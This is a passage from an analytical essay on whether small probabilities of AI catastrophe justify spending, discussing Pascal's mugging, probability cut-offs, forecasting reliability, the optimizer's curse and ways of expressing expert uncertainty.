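The journalist Dylan Matthews made the best-known version of the Pascalian objection in 2015, after attending an effective altruism conference at Google. In the Vox article excerpted in *My expected value is bigger than yours (from Vox)* (2021), he reported that people there commonly told him that even a "very, very, very small likelihood" of reducing AI risk mattered more than global poverty, because 10<sup>52</sup> people might live in the future. Matthews objected that this logic could defend almost anything. It would require you to pay a wizard who said that humanity would go extinct unless you gave him $10 to cast a spell.

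In *The Great AI Swindle*, Evans (2015) complained that it is easy to make the sums come out right by inventing billions of imaginary people.

Matthews also doubted that anybody could tell how much a $1,000 donation to an AI safety charity would lower the chance of extinction. In expectation, it would save an enormous number of future lives if it lowered the chance by 10<sup>−17</sup>, but less than a trillionth of one life if it lowered it by 10<sup>−66</sup>.

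In *Stop Adding Zeroes* (2015), the blogger Scott Alexander replied that no one should use the number 10<sup>−66</sup>. He described a researcher who is about to switch on a dangerous AI when a tornado picks him up, a meteorite hits him and a terrorist bomb goes off beneath him. This happens during a tied Trump–Sanders election, a week after the researcher won the lottery and just as he wins it again. Multiplying the odds of these events gives about 10<sup>−65</sup>, so someone who puts the chance that the donation will help at 10<sup>−66</sup> is claiming that it is even less likely than that story.

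Alexander is right that tiny numbers express great confidence, and that people who mean "I doubt it" shouldn't write 66 zeros. But his reply rules out only the smaller of Matthews's two figures. If a $1,000 donation reduces the risk by 10<sup>−17</sup>, it saves on average less than a ten-millionth of a life among people now alive. It looks worthwhile only to someone who also counts the 10<sup>52</sup> possible future lives, so Matthews was right about the reasoning he heard at the conference.

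He was less fair to the organizations he had in mind. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the AI safety nonprofit Yudkowsky founded, answered in *AI and Effective Altruism* that it rejects arguments based on Pascal's mugging. Its staff thought catastrophe was likely if nobody acted, and they would have given priority to other research if they had thought it very unlikely. In a 2011 comment on the post *People neglect small probability events*, Yudkowsky had advised colleagues never to answer "AI risks are small" with "but a small probability is still worth addressing," which he thought sounded like something people say to defend a weak argument.

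Skeptics can't use MIRI's defense, because they don't think catastrophe is likely. Anyone who argues from the skeptics' own probabilities has to give the reply that Yudkowsky advised against, and therefore show that probabilities as small as those skeptics report are worth addressing.

### Probabilities of an ordinary size

The probabilities that skeptics give are about as large as the risks that people routinely insure against. Fire insurance covers a yearly risk of about 0.28%, and few people would call buying it a Pascalian gamble. The skeptics in the collaboration put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 0.12%, which is smaller and covers a much longer period, but is still far larger than one in 10 quadrillion. They put the chance that most of humanity will die at 1%, which is larger than the yearly fire risk.

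One blogger who puts the risk at "maybe 1 or 2%" writes in *AI might kill everyone* that a person is a lot more likely to die from AI than in a car accident. That exaggerates the difference for an American, whose risk of dying on the road between now and 2100 is about 0.8% at current rates. But the comparison shows that people routinely guard against risks of about this size, for example by wearing seat belts.

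People's behavior is an imperfect guide to what they should do. Many homeowners, for example, buy fire insurance because their mortgage lender requires it. Wilkinson cites an experiment in which subjects would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss, and another in which many people considered an operation with a 1% risk of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk. He calls this foolish, and he seems right, because someone who treats 1% risks as zero will be wrong about one time in a hundred, which is often enough to matter over a lifetime of decisions.

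The word "Pascalian" has also become vaguer. *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* criticizes the way people now apply the term "Pascal's mugging" to any argument that combines low probabilities with huge stakes. Used that broadly, the term also covers the arguments for nuclear safety, flood defenses and most of a fire department's work, so applying it to an argument is no longer an objection.

A better objection is that averages matter only to people who can repeat the bet. *People neglect small probability events* quotes the mathematician John Baez, who says that you shouldn't always maximize expected utility if you only live once. The philosopher Bradley Monton similarly argues that a person who turns down a very small chance of a fortune will almost certainly never regret it.

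A government is in a different position because it faces many unlikely dangers at once. If it faced a hundred independent dangers, each with a 1% chance of happening this century, the chance of at least one happening would be 63%. At 0.12% each, it would still be 11%. At 10<sup>−17</sup> each, it would be practically zero, and the government would almost certainly never need the protection it paid for. So the appeal to averages gives some support for acting on the skeptics' numbers and none for paying the mugger. That support is weaker for extinction than for other disasters, because a country that loses everyone on one bet has no later bets to offset the loss.

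### The effect of a single grant

A more careful critic can accept all of this and point out that no one is proposing to eliminate the whole 0.12% risk. The value of an action depends on how much it lowers the probability, and one grant, one article or an afternoon of one official's time would lower it by a tiny amount.

Suppose the world spends $3 billion a year on AI safety for ten years, and that a 1% increase in the budget lowers the risk by 0.01%, the more optimistic of the two assumptions in the table of budgets. An extra $1 million grant raises total spending by one part in 30,000 and lowers the risk by one part in 3 million. For someone who puts the probability of catastrophe at 0.12%, the grant therefore reduces it by about 1 in 2.5 billion, which is much closer to the probabilities that made the mugging look absurd.

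Kosonen calls this the "No Difference Argument." In an interview published as *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*, she considers it the strongest of the three arguments from small probabilities that she examines. The other two are that existential risks are themselves too unlikely to count, and that the future will probably be too small to matter much.

People who work on AI risk usually answer by pointing to elections. Ryan Carey's *A response to Matthews on AI Risk* quotes Rob Wiblin, who estimated that a volunteer in an American presidential campaign has a 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10 million chance of changing the result. Wiblin had never heard anyone dismiss campaigning just because it combines a low probability with a high payoff, though some people think it is a waste of time. Bostrom made the same comparison when MIRI asked him about a remark he had made at the conference Matthews wrote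 about. He had meant that any one member of the audience was very unlikely to save the world from AI, not that catastrophe itself was very unlikely.

Vaccination works much the same way. One person's measles shot almost never determines whether a city has an outbreak, but the decisions of all its residents do. It would be a mistake for each resident to skip the shot, reasoning that it makes no difference.

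In Kosonen's example of this mistake, an asteroid is heading for Earth, and there are a million defense systems, each cheap to fire and with a 1-in-100,000 chance of hitting it. If every operator ignores chances that small, nobody fires and everybody dies. If they all fire, the chance that they all miss is less than 1 in 20,000. The philosopher Derek Parfit made the general point in 1984: people can usually ignore a very small chance, but not when it affects a very large number of people or when they take it a very large number of times.

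The same reasoning applies to harm. Kosonen describes a man who fires a gun into the air at a crowded celebration. Each person in the crowd enjoys the noise and has a negligible chance of being hit, yet the bullet will probably hit someone. The man can't excuse himself by rounding each person's risk down to zero.

So it is natural to evaluate the joint effort. In a 2013 passage that MIRI quotes, Yudkowsky wrote that when a large project either succeeds or fails, each extra dollar unavoidably adds only a small probability of success. In his view, funding such a project becomes Pascal's wager only if the entire route to a good outcome has a tiny chance of working.

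A public funder is often large enough to account for most of the joint effort. A government program that removed one hundredth of the skeptics' 0.12% risk would lower the probability of catastrophe by 1 in 83,000. That is about 30,000 times the effect of the $1 million grant, and about a fifth of the reduction that the household in the earlier example got from its smoke alarm. Officials running a program of this size can judge its effect without considering what others will do.

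### Where the election comparison fails

A campaign volunteer knows how votes decide an election, and past results show how often the margin is small. Even Wiblin's range, which spans a factor of 100, is based on records of turnout and vote totals.

Enough votes will win an election, but nobody knows whether enough AI safety research would prevent a catastrophe. There is no fixed amount that suffices, and results from different projects may not add up. Safety research might also speed up AI development, whereas a vote for a candidate can't become a vote for the opponent. The comparison with voting can't show that the joint research effort works, and if that effort achieves nothing, a share of it is worth nothing too.

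Effort put into an election also has a chance to matter more often than AI safety work does, because the election definitely takes place and, in a close one, each side has roughly even odds. The skeptics' estimate implies a 99.88% chance that no existential catastrophe will happen this century. If they are right, most safety work will turn out to have been unnecessary, just as most smoke alarms never detect a dangerous fire.

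*People neglect small probability events* quotes an interview that the charity evaluator GiveWell conducted with MIRI, known at the time as the Singularity Institute. GiveWell's interviewer accepted many of the institute's controversial premises but was not convinced that it had the right team or approach. Some people had argued that this didn't matter because even an infinitesimal chance of success would make the project worthwhile. The interviewer sensibly called that a Pascal's mugging and insisted on a credible, workable approach first.

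A funder can apply this standard without rejecting small probabilities in general. It can ask whether the whole program a grant belongs to has a realistic chance of noticeably reducing the risk. If it does, the grant's small share is no objection, but if it doesn't, multiplying by 8 billion lives doesn't justify the grant.

### Rules that ignore small probabilities

A critic might prefer to treat every probability below some threshold as zero, rather than weigh each case. In 1713 the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli described a game in which a player tosses a coin until it lands heads, and the prize doubles with every toss. The expected prize is infinite, but no sensible person would pay much to play. Bernoulli suggested ignoring the very unlikely long runs. He reportedly considered a run of more than five tosses "morally impossible," although its probability is about 3%. A threshold that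 high would also dismiss the risks that people insure their houses against.

Later writers put the threshold much lower. The naturalist Buffon chose 1 in 10,000, because that was the chance that a 56-year-old man would die on a given day, and reasonable men of that age don't worry about it. Condorcet, a mathematician, proposed 1 in 144,768 on similar grounds. Monton sets his threshold at 1 in 2 quadrillion, though he thinks people may reasonably choose different ones.

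The table applies these cut-offs to the skeptics' 0.12% and to the other probabilities discussed above.

| Event or effect | Probability | Buffon: 1 in 10,000 | Condorcet: 1 in 144,768 | Monton: 1 in 2 quadrillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | 1 in 830 | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Same risk, one decade | 1 in 6,200 | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Same risk, one year | 1 in 62,000 | Ignored | Counts | Counts |
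| Same risk, one day | 1 in 23 million | Ignored | Ignored | Counts |
| Program that removes a hundredth of the risk to 2100 | 1 in 83,000 | Ignored | Counts | Counts |
| $1 million grant | 1 in 2.5 billion | Ignored | Ignored | Counts |
| Bostrom's mugger keeps his promise | 1 in 10 quadrillion | Ignored | Ignored | Ignored |

Monton's cut-off rules out the mugger but no version of the skeptic's risk, not even the effect of a single grant. Buffon's is the only one of the three that threatens the case for a large program, but it is hard to use because the result depends on the period over which the risk is measured. As the table shows, the 0.12% risk to 2100 is well above his cut-off, while the same risk per year, about 0.0016%, is below it. A legislature using this cut-off would ignore the danger if it budgeted annually but would have to take it seriously if it planned ten years ahead.

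The partition problem is that any risk can be divided into pieces small enough to ignore. Kosonen gives the example of an existential catastrophe from a pandemic between 1 and 2 p.m. on January 4, 2055. The chance is tiny, and so is the chance for the following hour, but it would be mad to ignore the whole century's risk for that reason. Buffon's own example has the same defect. A man who faces a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying each day has about a 3.6% chance of dying within a year, which is a good reason to make a will.

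One possible fix is to treat equally good outcomes as the same outcome, whenever they happen. Kosonen doubts that this works, because each second before a catastrophe might add a little value to the world, and a catastrophe one second later would then count as a separate outcome.

Simple cut-offs, which round tiny chances down to zero, also imply that a free lottery ticket with a tiny chance of winning is only as good as no ticket, even though the ticket can only help. Using small chances to break ties solves this case but fails in more complicated ones.

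The philosopher Nicholas Smith offers another defense of cut-offs. He argues that real people can't calculate probabilities to infinite precision, so a reasonable theory should let them treat a sufficiently small probability as zero. Wilkinson replies that the same tolerance should apply to the cut-off itself. If people may ignore any probability below *ε*, they should also be free to ignore one slightly above it, and by repeating this step they could ignore every probability.

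Kosonen's thesis compares more sophisticated rules. One of them, "tail discounting", ranks possible outcomes from best to worst and ignores a small slice at each end. It avoids both the partition problem and the trouble with free lottery tickets. But a person who follows it can end up paying for something they could have kept for free, which is a strange result for a theory of rational choice.

Tail discounting also gives little reason to dismiss AI risk. With Buffon's number as the cut-off, it removes only the worst 0.01% of outcomes. Even if extinction is the worst possible outcome, most of a 0.12% chance of it remains. If a program lowers that chance slightly, the improvement still counts in full, because the rule applies to the probability of an outcome, not the size of a change.

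To dismiss the effect of a small grant, a critic needs what Kosonen calls "state discounting," which means ignoring any situation that is unlikely enough. Catastrophe may happen whatever the funder does, it may not happen whatever the funder does, or the grant may decide whether it happens. The third situation is usually unlikely enough to ignore. But people who follow the known versions of this rule either prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, or pick options that are worse in some respect and better in none. The operators of the asteroid defenses would also not fire if they followed them.

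A critic could amend the rule to take other people's choices into account. Kosonen argues that this would save the Earth from the asteroid but would also bring back the case for reducing existential risk, because a large group acting together plausibly has more than a negligible effect. Kosonen (2023), *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future*, concludes that ignoring small probabilities does not undermine longtermism. That reply depends on the group's effect being large enough. Kosonen relies on estimates like Toby Ord's 10% for AI, but the table shows that with a skeptic's 0.12%, even a fairly successful program falls below Buffon's line. A program that removed a tenth of the risk would just clear it.

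But Buffon's number is too high to be a general rule. If people should ignore any precaution that reduces a risk by less than that number, then a household with a 1-in-10,000 risk of a fatal fire should not buy a smoke alarm.

### Which versions are Pascalian

The argument is Pascalian when it multiplies a tiny reduction in risk by an astronomical number of future people. The clearest case is the $1,000 donation that lowers the chance of extinction by 10<sup>−17</sup>. If a critic divides that probability by a million, a supporter can get the same result by imagining a million times as many future people. Anyone can use this reasoning, as when a stranger in a pub asks for a free pint in *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, relying only on plausible facts about the long-term future and the infinitesimal chance that an everyday action will affect it.

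An argument that multiplies a moderate reduction in risk by the number of people alive today differs from the mugger's because evidence can defeat it. The program that removes a hundredth of a 0.12% risk saves about 96,000 lives in expectation, and the American lives among them account for the $41 billion calculated earlier. If a critic shows that the program is a thousand times less effective, that figure falls to $41 million. Its supporters can't make up the difference by claiming a larger payoff, as the mugger can, because the number of people alive today is fixed.

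Some versions of the argument fall between these two. If we count 10<sup>14</sup> future lives, the same program would save more than a billion in expectation. Calling this a mugging is misleading, because the program reduces risk by no less than before, but the total now depends on how long humanity will last. The argument becomes Pascalian if most of those lives come from extremely unlikely scenarios. Tarsney (2023) finds that the case for longtermism looks robust for people who simply maximize expected value and don't mind relying on minuscule probabilities of astronomical payoffs. A skeptic who does mind can leave those scenarios out and still use the argument from present lives.

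For a skeptic with a much lower probability, that argument justifies almost no spending. At Thorstad's figure of one in five million, reducing the risk by 1% would be worth about $7 million to the United States. Persuading him to support a program costing billions would require counting the benefit to future people, and he would be right to compare his opponents to Pascal's mugger if they answered each of his doubts by assuming a larger future population.

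## Whether the numbers are reliable enough to act on

A 0.12% chance of catastrophe is large enough to matter if it is a real estimate. But nobody has observed an AI catastrophe or tested a theory of how one would happen, so a skeptic's 0.12% could easily be wrong by a factor of ten or a hundred. How much weight the figure deserves depends partly on where it came from.

### What a skeptic's number may express

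Four skeptics could all say "one in a thousand" and mean different things by it.

One skeptic estimates the risk in steps. She gives a 90% chance that AI will far surpass human abilities, a 2% chance that such a system would try to seize control, and a 6% chance that the attempt would succeed and kill nearly everyone. Multiplying these gives about one in a thousand. She can use the result in a cost-benefit calculation, and she can see from the separate steps where effort would help. For example, better defenses that halved the 6% would halve the total.

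Her colleague has studied the same question and concluded that the risk is practically zero. But he allows a 1% chance that his reasoning is mistaken, in which case he thinks the risk would be 10%. His overall estimate is therefore also one in a thousand, and the expected loss is the same. But he can't name a step worth working on, so he would do best to fund a check of his reasoning first.

Another skeptic finds the arguments for catastrophe weak but raises her probability because some capable people believe them. This makes sense if those people have evidence she lacks, but less sense if they have been deferring to one another. The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, describes how a prominent researcher's guess of 5% can become the moderate position in a field as others adjust their answers toward it. Before spending much, she should find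 out how many of those people formed their opinions independently.

The last skeptic gave a number because a survey asked for one. The experiment on question formats suggests that such a number might have been almost a million times lower if the survey had asked for odds instead of a percentage. Because the answer depends so much on the format, a person who gives one isn't committed to anything until they have thought about what removing the risk would be worth.

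Real answers probably mix all of these, and surveys rarely separate them. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that no standard method exists for calculating the probability of an AI catastrophe. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), analysts of catastrophic risk tend to express uncertainty through narrative and multiple scenarios instead of explicit probabilities, which makes it hard for officials to use their work to set priorities.

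### Narayanan and Kapoor's objection

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a doubter only with past cases, a theory, or a record of good judgment. They think all three fail for AI catastrophe.

Car insurers estimate risk from past accidents among similar drivers (the "reference class"), and their estimates might vary by 20% or so depending on which drivers they count as similar. For AI, proposed reference classes include animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we can't learn from any of these whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

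A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. No one has seen an asteroid destroy a civilization, but astronomers have recorded thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to larger ones. Data from nuclear weapons tests help them work out how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests. For AI, the unknowns are technological progress and government, which nobody has equations for.

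The forecasts therefore rest on judgment, and forecasters disagree widely. In the 2022 tournament, an AI expert at the 75th percentile put the chance of extinction from AI at 12%, at least 100 times the answer of a superforecaster at the 25th percentile. The participants' written explanations did little to settle who was right. For example, participants raised the possibility that an AI might accidentally wipe out humanity by cooling the planet to make computers run faster.

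Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster's record on other questions can't reveal a habit of overstating rare risks. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who answer questions about events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always gives the true probability. G does too, but never goes below 1%. F is better, but how many forecasts would it take for F to have a 95% chance of scoring higher?

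Let *ε* be G's floor, here 0.01. The two forecasters differ only on the fraction *ε* of events whose true probability is below the floor. On those events, F's average advantage under the logarithmic score, a common way to grade forecasts, is about the size of *ε*. Averaged across all events, the advantage is around *ε*<sup>2</sup>, or 0.0001, while luck changes individual scores by far more. It takes about 1/*ε*<sup>4</sup> forecasts, or a hundred million, for the luck to average out. Under the Brier score, another common measure, it takes about 1/*ε*<sup>6</sup> forecasts, or a trillion.

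This example is less general than it looks. The number is so large because 99% of the questions are about events on which F and G agree, and because they answer different sets of questions. A test using only rare events would be much quicker. If a forecaster gives 1% to each of 300 independent events and none happens, the forecaster has probably been exaggerating, since that result would have only a 5% chance if the forecasts were right. So researchers could catch someone who overstates rare risks in general. They still couldn't tell whether that person overstates the risk from AI, because nobody can test 300 independent forecasts of AI catastrophe, and skill at predicting other events, such as floods, may not carry over to AI.

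Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that forecasters tend to give estimates that are too high. Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who answers zero and is wrong receives an infinite penalty. A forecaster who finds a wide range of probabilities plausible does best by reporting their average, which can be well above the median. Suppose a skeptic thinks 0.001%, 0.1% and 5% are equally likely to be the right figure. The median is 0.1%, but the average is 1.7%. But the average is the correct number for calculating expected loss, so a skeptic who reports 0.1% understates that loss by a factor of 17.

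Their conclusion is also narrower than their essay's title may suggest. They oppose using the numbers in public policy, partly because they think governments owe citizens a justification for coercive rules, but they accept that forecasts may help companies and other private decision makers. A foundation could agree with most of the essay and still use its own estimate of the risk when deciding on a research grant.

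### Hickman's reply

Molly Hickman, who worked at the forecasting site Metaculus, defends giving probabilities in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024). Hickman points out that people who refuse to give them still make claims about the future when they call a risk "negligible" or "not urgent," and that listeners interpret those words very differently.

Numbers also show how a person would respond to evidence. In Hickman's example, a skeptic puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at one in a million, and a worried person puts it at 10%. Then AI enables a cyberattack that shuts down the American power grid for a day. The skeptic had given such an attack a 1% chance and now raises the risk of catastrophe to one in a thousand. The worried person had already thought the attack 80% likely, so moves only to 10.2%.

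The skeptic's numbers in this example are inconsistent. If the attack has a 1% chance of happening, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing catastrophe if it does, then the probability of catastrophe is at least 1% × 0.1%, or one in 100,000, which is ten times the stated figure. In a way, this error supports Hickman's case, because nobody could have found it if the skeptic had just said "negligible."

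Hickman cites the war in Ukraine as evidence that forecasts are useful. In December 2021 Metaculus users gave a 34% chance that Russia would invade before 2023. The figure rose to 45% by late January and 70% on February 11, while newspapers were publishing confident articles on both sides. Russia invaded on February 24. This case gives little reason to trust a figure for human extinction by 2100, because troops were already massing at the border and the question had an answer within months. Narayanan and Kapoor support forecasting of that kind, including forecasts of what AI will be able to do.

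### Unreliable low numbers

If nobody can estimate the risk of AI catastrophe, nobody can be confident that it is low. When Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary and would probably increase the danger, one reader asked how they could know that, given how unreliable they think such forecasts are. Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible, and the reader asked whether those policies shouldn't also do some good if the risk is high.

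Narayanan and Kapoor say in a footnote that the burden of proof falls on people who want to restrict others' freedom. That is a reasonable rule for a ban, but it doesn't favor low estimates over high ones in decisions about research funding, where the government either spends or withholds the same public money.

Another reader pointed out that forecasts of AI catastrophe usually account for whatever people will do to prevent it, which is a problem for skeptics' forecasts in particular. If astronomers found a large asteroid on course for Earth and engineers were sure to deflect it, the forecast probability of an impact would be close to zero, but cancelling the deflection for that reason would be absurd. The risk from AI without prevention is hard even to define, because companies make their systems controllable in order to sell them. If a skeptic says 0.12% because they are sure society will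 take precautions, their reasoning supports funding those precautions.

### Cowen and Alexander on radical uncertainty

In *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, the economist Tyler Cowen (2023) draws a more optimistic conclusion from ignorance. He argues that nobody can foresee the results of AI, just as nobody at the start of the printing press or the fossil fuel era foresaw what would follow. He therefore favors responding to predictions of doom with "radical agnosticism," which treats every specific future, including extinction, as a distant possibility. He also thinks long arguments about the subject make people too gloomy, because destruction is easier to describe than the many adjustments that hold a society together.

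The blogger Scott Alexander replied in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* that Cowen had gone from "we have no idea what will happen" to "it will be fine." Alexander imagines an alien starship a hundred miles long approaching Earth. People would not know what to expect, but no one would conclude from this that there was nothing to worry about.

Alexander considers three ways to repair the argument. The first is to give extinction a low base rate, because a hundred major inventions have not killed everyone. But counting the times a more intelligent human species replaced its predecessor gives a base rate near 100%. The second is to say that extinction is one of a hundred possible outcomes, so its probability is 1%. That figure depends entirely on how one divides up the outcomes, and a person could lower it just by thinking of more ways for the aliens in his example to be friendly. The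 third is to treat a danger as having zero probability until someone proves it exists. Alexander compares this to doctors who said there was no evidence that the new coronavirus spread between people, before anyone had looked.

Alexander is right about all three, but his own rule for total uncertainty has a similar weakness. He says that someone who knows nothing about a statement should give it a 50% chance. Applied to "AI will kill everyone," the rule would produce a frightening number far too easily. titotal illustrates how humility can mislead with a man who knows little about volcanoes. The man thinks it would be arrogant to be 99% sure that the Yellowstone supervolcano won't erupt in the next 50 years, so he puts the chance of an eruption at 5%. The best scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000. People can know very little about an event and still have good reason to think it unlikely.

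Cowen has a better argument that Alexander's reply doesn't address. He thinks the long period of stability that Americans are used to is ending anyway, so keeping things as they are isn't an option. He adds that slowing AI down also has unpredictable effects, such as letting China take the lead. This is a fair objection to assuming that a pause would be safe, but not to research. According to the description of his EconTalk podcast episode, which he reposted in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (2023), Cowen argued that worried people need to make a more convincing case and are too willing to give the state more power. A skeptic can hold that view of regulation and still fund safety work. Cowen has paid for some work on aligning AI with human intentions through his grant program, Emergent Ventures.

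### When the calculation itself may be wrong

The lowest estimates of AI risk have a special problem, which Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked out for particle accelerators. Suppose a safety report puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion. That is the chance of disaster if the report's argument is sound. The full probability also has to include the cases where it isn't. If *X* is the disaster and *A* means that the argument is sound, then

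*P*(*X*) = *P*(*X* | *A*) × *P*(*A*) + *P*(*X* | not *A*) × *P*(not *A*)

Suppose there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument has a serious flaw, and a one in a thousand chance of disaster if it does. The risk of disaster from a flawed argument is then one in a million. That is a thousand times the report's own figure, so almost all the risk comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong.

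Assuming only a one-in-a-thousand chance that the report is wrong is generous. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if every paper were scrutinized as closely as those in leading journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff get the dose wrong in 1 to 2% of drug administrations, even though lives depend on it. In the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, physicists predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they had ignored the reaction of one isotope of lithium.

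The accelerator reports had errors too. One analysis used an argument with about 30 steps to put the yearly chance of a catastrophe at the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York below two in a billion. If each step has a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error is 0.3%, which is far higher than the calculated risk. The collider had been running for five years when Tegmark and Bostrom noticed that the argument relied on Earth's survival so far, which is weaker evidence than it seems because nobody would be alive to observe its destruction. Their corrected estimate was even lower.

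*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies this reasoning to courts judging such experiments. A physicist who had worked on the safety of the Large Hadron Collider spoke of probabilities below 10<sup>−40</sup>. The article suggests that a judge should instead consider the chance that the assessment is wrong, which might be one in ten or one in a hundred.

Ord and colleagues argue that allowing for error tends to raise an estimate of one in a billion, because practically any other value is higher, even though uncertainty could in principle lower a probability as easily as raise it. The effect nearly disappears for moderate estimates, where a small allowance for error might change 10% to 10.001%.

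This correction matters a lot for an estimate as low as Thorstad's one in five million. If there is a one in a thousand chance that his reasoning is flawed, and the risk is 1% if it is, the total risk becomes about one in 100,000, or 50 times his estimate. Removing all the risk would then be worth about $34 billion to Americans instead of $700 million. Putting the chance of a flaw below one in a thousand would take remarkable confidence in an argument about future technology.

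A skeptic at 0.12% is in between. Arguments about how fast the world changes are less secure than arguments in physics, so a 10% chance that the skeptic's argument is wrong is a modest allowance. If the risk would be 5% in that case, the total rises from 0.12% to about 0.6%. But a skeptic whose estimate already includes this allowance shouldn't add it again. This applies to the colleague whose entire one-in-a-thousand estimate came from doubts about his own reasoning.

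The formula's weak point is the probability of catastrophe if the argument fails. Ord and colleagues admit that people have very little idea what value to give this probability, and Narayanan and Kapoor add that no model can supply one. The formula is therefore more useful for showing that someone is too confident in a tiny probability than for calculating a better one. It also doesn't turn every remote fear into a serious risk. Dropping a pencil might conceivably destroy the world, but so might not dropping it, and the two possibilities cancel out because there is no reason to favor either.

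### The optimizer's curse

A different kind of error makes the most alarming estimates too high. Suppose three dangers are equally serious and an analyst estimates each one with some random error. The highest estimate will usually be the one with the largest upward error. If the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate will be too high by 0.85 on average, even if the analyst is unbiased. This effect is called the optimizer's curse, and *The optimizer’s curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, traces the name to a 2006 paper by James Smith and Robert Winkler. The usual remedy is to move each estimate toward the typical value for its group, with the noisiest estimates moved the most.

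titotal (2026), in *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?*, applied this to lists that rank threats to humanity. The model had 100 threats, most of them with true probabilities around one in a million or less. A fictional researcher estimated each one, with errors that were often as large as a factor of 100 in either direction. The top threat typically looked like a 1% risk, and its median overestimate was a factor of about 60,000. In one run, the researcher's leading threat had an estimated probability of 6.64% and a true probability of 0.00002%.

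The curse also makes speculative dangers look worse relative to familiar ones. When titotal gave half the threats smaller estimation errors, to represent well-understood dangers, the top speculative threat appeared 175 times as dangerous as the top well-understood one but was actually a quarter as dangerous. Toby Ord estimates that the existential risk from AI is about 100 times that from nuclear war, so titotal thinks Ord could correct for the curse and, without contradicting himself, conclude that nuclear war is the greater threat.

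The size of the effect depends on assumptions that nobody can check. With ten threats instead of 100, the overestimate falls to about a thousandfold. One commenter objected that the true risks in the model fall within a narrow band while the errors range over eight orders of magnitude, which more or less guarantees the result. titotal then tried a wider spread of true risks and smaller errors, and the median overestimate was still more than a hundredfold.

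How far a risk estimate should be corrected depends heavily on how large the errors in such estimates usually are. Suppose a typical threat has a one in a million chance of causing extinction, give or take a factor of ten, and someone estimates the risk from AI at 1%. If such estimates are usually off by a factor of 100, the corrected median is about 1 in 160,000. If they are usually off by a factor of three, it is about 1 in 550. Expected loss depends on the mean, which is higher than the median when the uncertainty is skewed toward high values. With errors of a factor of 100, the mean is about 1 in 19,000, more than eight times the median, so titotal's median factors exaggerate how far a funder should cut its budget.

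Another commenter doubted that the curse applies to AI, because people such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio came to worry about AI through arguments and recent progress, and many others identified the danger long before anyone ranked it on a list. titotal replied that the early rankings may have influenced everyone who came later, and that surveys cover AI instead of supervolcanoes because someone once ranked it highly. The deferential skeptic has the most reason to worry about this, since her number comes from the people most likely to have overestimated. A skeptic who built her own model without choosing AI for its high score needs a much smaller correction.

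Correcting for model error mostly raises very low estimates, while correcting for the optimizer's curse mostly lowers high ones. Neither correction gives a skeptic whose estimate is 0.12% a strong reason to move to one in a billion or to 20%.

### Ranges and cautious rules

A skeptic who doubts a single figure might prefer to give a range. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) describes ranges as a way to express limited knowledge. For example, an evaluator can say that a model has a 25% to 50% chance of giving inaccurate information, rather than a 40% chance.

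A funder who has a range of probabilities needs a rule for deciding how to act on it. Suppose a skeptic puts the probability of extinction from AI between 0.01% and 1%, and a $10 billion program would remove one thousandth of the risk. If American lives are valued at $3.4 quadrillion in total, the program is worth between $340 million and $34 billion. A funder who plans for the worst case would use 1% and pay for the program, while one who wants to avoid unnecessary spending would use 0.01% and decline. A third possible rule is to change current plans only if every number in the range supports the change, which in this case also means not paying.

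*Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) presents the first two rules as options for regulators. They can use the upper end of a range, which deliberately overestimates the risk to be cautious, or the lower end, which deliberately underestimates it to avoid needless regulation. A critic who says the government should do nothing because the numbers are too uncertain has in effect chosen the lower end, and should justify that choice.

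Caution is hard to apply because both ignoring AI risk and banning AI have bad worst cases. Ignoring the risk could end in extinction, while a ban could mean giving up cures that would have saved hundreds of millions of people. The ends of the range are also guesses. In this example, the program breaks even at 0.29%, so a skeptic who lowered the top of the range from 1% to 0.2% would reverse the cautious funder's decision.

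### Belief and Plausibility

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026), Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology proposes a different way to report what experts don't know. He starts with a six-sided die. You have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank, and the other three are hidden.

If you can see three sides of a six-sided die and only one has a star, the chance of rolling a star is between one in six and four in six. Lohn calls the lower figure, which counts only the star you can see, the Belief, and the upper figure, which assumes that every hidden side has a star, the Plausibility. A natural estimate within that range is one in three, the share of stars on the sides you can see. The gap between Belief and Plausibility is due to ignorance and would close if you could see the whole die.

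Lohn would ask experts for three numbers that add up to 100%: how certain they are that an AI catastrophe will happen, how certain they are that it won't, and how much they don't know. The first number is called belief, and 100% minus the second is called plausibility. To get an ordinary probability, Lohn divides the first number by the sum of the first two, which leaves out what the experts don't know.

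The adversarial collaboration's two groups began with median probabilities of 0.1% and 25%, a 250-fold difference. Lohn shows that both groups could have had the same Belief.

| | Skeptics | Concerned group |
|---|---|---|
| Certain of catastrophe (Belief) | 0.05% | 0.05% |
| Certain of no catastrophe | 49.95% | 0.15% |
| Don't know | 50% | 99.8% |
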